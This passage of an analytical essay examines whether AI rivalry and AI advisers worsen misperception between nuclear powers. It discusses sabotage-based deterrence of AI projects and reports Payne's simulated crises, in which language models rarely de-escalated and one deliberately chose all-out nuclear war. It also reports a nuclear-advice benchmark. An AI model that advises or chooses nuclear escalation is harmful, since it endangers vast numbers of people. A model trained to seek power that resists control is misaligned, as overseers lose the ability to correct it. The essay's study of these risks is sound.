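| Advocates of racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | No amount is enough |
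| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Over 33% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Over 11% |

These percentages are only illustrations, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the order of their payoffs matters more than the numbers. But the table shows why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work with imperfect inspections. If mutual restraint is far better than any other outcome, a state can accept a considerable risk that its rival is cheating.

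Rendall and colleagues do not cite Jervis either, but they describe a security dilemma in which the mere possibility of a decisive advantage drives both sides to race. They doubt that China has started racing. Its public statements and behaviour do not suggest a rush to superintelligence, and much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies that gain from it. The United States has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. If Washington nevertheless treats China as if it were racing, China may start to do so. This is the overestimation of hostility that Jervis warned about. However, public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide.

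### The case for deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states expect rivals to sabotage any attempt to dominate the world through AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed.

Sabotage would begin with spying on a rival's developers. If a project looked dangerous, agents or hackers could secretly corrupt its training data or cause its chips to fail. Open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems would come next, followed in the worst case by missile strikes on data centres or threats against other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think states already face this threat because large data centres are hard to protect. Burying a data centre could make construction take three to five times as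 long, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

They want governments to agree on which actions are more serious than others, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a centre that only serves ordinary customers. They also want states to agree not to fortify data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. Jervis had likewise argued that defences become threatening when peace depends on both sides being vulnerable.

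Hendrycks and colleagues do not cite Jervis, but their proposal combines parts of his spiral and deterrence models. They say that states compete because they need security, not because they want to dominate, which is the premise of the spiral model, yet they prescribe threats as the remedy, as the deterrence model does. Jervis's account of nuclear weapons combined the two in a similar way, but a state with a second-strike capability can wait more safely than one that relies on sabotage, which has to act before its rival finishes the project and faces more danger from waiting as the project advances.

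Dodge and Hochberg's argument is much closer to the deterrence model, though they do not cite Jervis. They trace the conflict to China's aims, which they consider incompatible with American ones. They expect that China would sign an AI treaty and cheat, while American courts would make the United States comply. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms agreements. They also think China wants regulation because it is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down. They recommend denying advanced chips and expertise to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea while the United States develops AI as fast as possible.

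The Versailles example is a good reason not to rely on a treaty that nobody will enforce, but it does not show what China wants now. A frightened state that was behind would also want its rival to slow down, so China's support for regulation fits both models. The recommended controls are also vulnerable to evasion. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in Singapore in which three men allegedly lied about where servers with restricted chips were going, and at least eleven Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. They call for stricter enforcement in response. They say that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of the article containing its arguments about verification and chip controls, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

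### Can states see enough of each other's progress?

Restraint and deterrence both require information about the other side. Katzke and Futerman accept that nobody could monitor all AI, but think satellites could see the enormous data centres that a superintelligence project would need. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could supply further evidence. Dodge and Hochberg call effective verification nearly impossible, but their example of the model with many uses concerns software that already exists, so it is a weaker objection to a treaty that limits only the largest new projects.

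A satellite can show how large a data centre is, but not what its computers are doing. Inspectors could find out more, but they might also learn secrets that would help their own side in a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this trade-off the main obstacle to arms control in general. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could one day inspect a site and report only whether it complies, though they admit this is speculative.

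A state that holds back needs to be confident that no secret project exists anywhere, while one planning sabotage needs to know where a particular project is and how close it is to success. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect both kinds of information to become harder to get, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers make the same progress without giant data centres.

### Would sabotage start a spiral?

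Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage to the Stuxnet attack on Iran, an awkward precedent because Iran responded by building up its own cyber forces. Spying on AI projects could cause the same alarm as other network intrusions.

Secrecy can also undermine deterrence, which, as Hendrycks and colleagues insist, works only if the threat is known. They note that training an AI system is unpredictable enough for sabotage to pass for an ordinary fault. That makes retaliation less likely, but a government that blames a software bug learns nothing about its rival's resolve. It might also blame its rival for a real bug.

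Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise several other objections. Important projects will probably have much better security than today's companies, and AI may help them fix security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a government that misjudged what was inside a data centre might fire on it. The arrangement would also deter no one unless every major power understood it. States might also train AI systems to prevail over their rivals, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power and harder to control.

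*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they intend the standoff to last only until states have agreed on inspections and can develop AI slowly together. They also say they are describing an existing situation, not calling for attacks. None of this removes the risk of a mistaken strike. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question open, because a race could also lead to nuclear war and deterrence might at least buy time for safety research.

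### Would a decisive advantage defeat reassurance?

In Jervis's terms, a technology that let its first owner disarm everyone else would be an extreme case of offensive advantage, and reassurance would be very difficult. If holding back alone were worth −20 instead of 0 in Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state would have to be more than 72 per cent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, up from 11 per cent.

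In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it. They would decide against it if an inspection system reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent, or if there were stronger evidence that the technology is hard to control.

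The advantage may also be smaller than advocates of racing expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that rivals could steal the finished system or sabotage its development. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. But as with the generals of 1914, leaders' beliefs matter more than who is right. Leaders who believe in the advantage but not in the danger of losing control will see a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance will not sway them. Those who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are unlikely to start a war over it or to prepare for its dangers.

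Rendall and colleagues suggest that rival states could reassure each other, without needing much trust, by sharing research on keeping AI under control. Each has a reason to share it, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect, because a lock does not make a warhead more powerful, while methods that make an AI system more obedient could also make it a better weapon.

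## Does AI make misperception in a nuclear crisis more likely?

Jervis thought nuclear weapons made peace more secure as long as both sides had a second-strike capability, which usually means hiding some of the weapons. If AI helped one state find its rival's hidden weapons, or if the rival merely believed it could, the rival would have a reason to fire early in a crisis.

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI might help track missiles on land and at sea. Drones could watch the vehicles that carry mobile missiles, and algorithms could combine reports from many sensors fast enough to track the vehicles in near real time. Underwater sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect missile submarines on their way to the open ocean.

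Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on new military technology at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, is not convinced this would work. An attacker has to track every launcher at once, across a large country, while the other side tries to hide them. A launcher can also move before a weapon reaches it. Underwater drones have little power and cannot communicate easily, and watching even a narrow passage would take a huge number of sensors. Better algorithms alone would not solve these problems.

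A disarming attack also has to be almost perfect. If a state has 20 mobile launchers and an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the attacker will destroy all 20 only 36 per cent of the time. Those are terrible odds for the attacker, but the state may also find a 36 per cent chance of losing its whole deterrent intolerable.

### Which states will take risks with AI?

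Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. A state that expects its missiles to survive can take time to check a warning, but one that fears losing its missiles or leaders within minutes may want machines to detect the attack and even start the response. By most accounts, the Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter that would hand launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

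If Horowitz is right, better surveillance could create a security dilemma. One state's submarine tracking might lead its rival to automate its own warning system, and an error in that system could start a war that neither state wanted.

The United States, which is confident in its second-strike capability, has been cautious about automation. It planned to keep a crew aboard its new B-21 bomber and promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has announced an uncrewed nuclear torpedo, Poseidon, though outsiders disagree about whether it exists. Horowitz expects vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to find automation more tempting.

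These cases are inconclusive. Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to weak conventional forces, which is a different motive from doubt about its second strike. He also suggests that autocrats may prefer machines because they distrust their own soldiers, and that would explain Russia and North Korea equally well. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia and Pakistan, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The other two are North Korea and Israel.

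Some automation might be stabilising. An uncrewed submarine that could stay at sea for years would make a small arsenal harder to destroy, although nobody would be on board to notice a mistake.

### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Even a state that keeps humans in charge may face automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored instruments, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when their training and accurate instruments contradicted it.

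In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system was at fault and reported a malfunction to his superiors. That system did not use machine learning, but an officer who trusted an AI system more than Petrov trusted his might pass on the next false alarm. An AI system would also have its own weakness, because its developers would have to train it on simulated nuclear attacks, with no real ones to learn from.

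An invented example shows why even a very good warning system needs a sceptical operator. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real. But if the operator believes that a crisis has raised the chance to one in 1,000, the same alarm seems 91 per cent likely to be real. Leaders who overestimate a rival's hostility, as Jervis thought they often do, will be more inclined to believe a false alarm.

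Horowitz expects trust in military AI to pass through three stages. In a hype period, people overestimate the technology, and automation bias is most dangerous. Accidents and disappointment may then produce a trust gap, in which people underestimate it. Union generals in the American Civil War showed a similar distrust when they kept muzzle-loading rifles although better ones were available. A military in a trust gap might ignore an AI system that could have exposed a false alarm. With experience, people's expectations come to match what the technology can do.

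This sequence is a simplified model, and Horowitz notes that some technologies never go through a hype period. He also says that militaries are too early in their use of AI for anyone to make even a weak empirical claim about its effect on nuclear stability. He identifies what to look for, but does not show that AI has made a nuclear crisis more or less likely.

### Leaders' biases and different ideas of deterrence

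McDermott (2026), a political psychologist at Brown University, is more pessimistic in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* because her analysis starts with the people in charge. She is most concerned about leaders who face few institutional constraints and choose advisers for loyalty. Such leaders are less likely to hear that they are wrong, or that a new weapon may not work as promised.

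She describes four biases. Overconfidence means being more confident than accurate. Weather forecasters learn to avoid it because they find out every day whether they were right, but nuclear crises are too rare for leaders to learn the same way. She explained the other three in a Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *Psychological Biases in the Era of Nuclear Weapons and AI*. One of them, the planning fallacy, leads people to underestimate how long a task will take and how complex it is, so a government may enter a crisis without a finished plan.

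The illusion of validity makes an event seem more likely when it comes with a good story. Someone might put the chance that any state will use a nuclear weapon at 10 per cent, then put the chance that Russia will use one in Ukraine at 40 per cent after hearing how a collapsing front might drive Putin to it. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because the first already includes nuclear use in Ukraine. The same bias could make a hostile plan seem a more convincing explanation than a blunder, an error Jervis also warned about.

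The prominence effect leads people to put security ahead of everything else they value. McDermott fears that a leader under attack will think only of retaliating, and suggests reminding leaders beforehand that they also want civilisation to survive.

McDermott says that AI reproduces human biases at scale and makes the same mistakes faster. Her evidence is mainly about racist and sexist output, which does not show that an AI adviser would be overconfident about war.

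Governments could also build their own assumptions about deterrence into AI systems. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West mean different things by the word. Russian doctrine describes "strategic deterrence" as a continuous effort to influence opponents in peace and war by military and other means, and scholars consider it more coercive than Western versions. An AI system built on one side's assumptions might therefore classify the other side's warning as preparation for an attack, even if it worked as designed.

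Human analysts can make the same mistake, so the added danger of AI comes from its speed and from the difficulty of seeing how it reached its conclusion. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions.

### Payne's simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three large language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

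The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more nuclear weapons and the other a larger army. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent, and forecast the opponent's next action. It then publicly announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

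The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000, which the models could not see. At nuclear levels there was also a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that made the action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

The table shows how well the models forecast each other. The bias is the opponent's actual score minus the forecast, so a positive number means the model underestimated its opponent's aggression.

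| Model | Average bias | Average size of error | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +43 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −55 | 149 | 51% | 8% |

These averages can mislead because the scale is uneven. Major conventional operations score 80, while a final nuclear warning scores 950. A model that forecast 80 correctly 19 times and missed one final warning would have an average bias of about +43, the same as GPT-5.2's. An average can also be small because large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

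Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made opponents back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions. For actions at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, Payne gives 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. Such actions occurred in 95 per cent of games, though the count includes threats to destroy cities as well as strikes.

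No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Payne finds this alarming, but the game's rules help to explain it. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. The game gave no points for peace, whereas real governments may make a concession because they value peace more than territory.

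GPT-5.2 also did better in games with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end. It twice reached all-out nuclear war, both times because an accident escalated a less extreme choice. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

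### Does the experiment support Jervis?

Payne says AI does make misperception more likely, and compares GPT-5.2's forecasts to the wishful thinking that he believes Jervis found before the First World War. But GPT-5.2 underestimated its rivals' aggression, whereas in the spiral model frightened states typically overestimate each other's hostility. Only Gemini's forecasts resemble that error on average. Jervis was also cautious about wishful thinking as a general explanation, and doubted that misjudged intentions were crucial in July 1914.

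GPT-5.2's defeats in the open-ended games seem to fit the deterrence model better, because its opponents learned to expect restraint and exploited it. In the games with deadlines, Claude and Gemini mistook GPT-5.2's earlier restraint for a sign that it would not use nuclear weapons.

The games were a poor test of the spiral model. That model concerns states that mainly want security, but Payne made one side the aggressor in every game. The forecasts also covered an opponent's actions, not its motives, so an AI model could correctly predict an attack and still be wrong about whether fear or ambition caused it.

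The closest test was a scenario in which each side received intelligence that the other was preparing a nuclear strike. Against Gemini, Claude suggested that both sides might be mistaking defensive preparations for offensive ones, and it de-escalated. Against GPT-5.2, Gemini launched an all-out attack on the fourth turn. Both sides' instructions stated that whoever struck first would probably survive, so a first strike was partly a response to the instructions. Claude's reference to a "security dilemma" is also weak evidence for Jervis's theory, because language models are trained on decades of writing about it.

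Payne also points to three games that used the same alliance scenario. Claude and Gemini escalated quickly against each other, GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated more slowly, and two copies of GPT-5.2 hardly escalated at all. He thinks this complicates the spiral model but supports Jervis's broader point that perceptions matter. Jervis never claimed that the same situation must always produce a spiral, so the result is compatible with his theory. But each pairing played only one game, so this is a weak test.

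The personalities Payne assigned to the leaders are another problem. One leader was told to be cautious and image-conscious, and the other to be unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Payne had the models play both roles and found that their differences persisted, so the roles probably do not explain why Claude differed from Gemini, but they could have made every model more aggressive.

The models' insights were also less impressive than Payne suggests. He praises GPT-5.2 for recognising an opponent's "erratic, dramatic gestures" and dangerously high tolerance for risk, but the briefing for that role had already described the opponent in almost the same words. He calls such assessments unprompted, although the models had to assess their opponents on every turn.

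### A larger test of nuclear advice

The August 2026 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues covers far more cases, though it is less like a real crisis. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 questions by changing the country involved and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 again and newer versions of Claude and Gemini. Each model answered every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

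In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

This low rate can be consistent with Payne's finding that almost every game reached the level of a nuclear strike, because a game contains many choices. Payne's appendix counts 28 actions at that level, excluding those that ended a game, among roughly 650 choices, or about 4 per cent. The benchmark's models also gave only one piece of advice and never faced an opponent who struck back, so its low rate does not show that models would stay restrained in a long crisis.

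The benchmark's more worrying result is that the advice often changed between answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Each pair of models in Payne's experiment played only six games across several scenarios, so some of the differences he found might disappear if he repeated the games.

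Models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, but in only 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this a bias, because states have different nuclear policies. Still, an American analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might get a more alarming answer than the situation justified.

Neither study shows whether AI judges rivals better or worse than people do. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison and did not include forecasts of what an opponent would do. Payne asked his models for them, but no human players made the same forecasts. He also expected newer versions to replace his three models soon, and they have.

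### Could AI reduce misperception?

AI could reduce misperception if it gave leaders more time or made them consider explanations they would otherwise miss. Horowitz suggests that an algorithm that recognised missile launches sooner would leave more time to check a warning. Zatsepina summarises other proposals, including using AI to explore a rival's aims and limits and to train leaders in simulated crises. She doubts that these would work in practice because they require transparent algorithms, shared rules and mutual trust.

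Some of them need less trust than she implies. A government can train its own leaders or add a second check to its own warning system without any agreement with its rivals. Imperfect forecasts could also be useful. If leaders tend to overestimate hostility, a model with no consistent bias might prompt them to reconsider, provided they knew how often it was badly wrong.

Asking for reflection may not be enough. McDermott recommends checklists that make leaders consider their values and their non-nuclear options before they act. Payne's models had to reflect in a similar way on every turn. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the same turn. Payne ran no games without the reflection stage, so it may have helped in other cases. People may also respond better than models to such prompts. According to the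 interview with McDermott, a few minutes of training made national security officials less overconfident.

Horowitz also proposes an agreement to share information about accidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Such an agreement would address a danger that Payne built into his games, where an opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Horowitz wants states to promise that a human will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons, but he expects the states least sure of their second-strike capability to be the least willing to agree.
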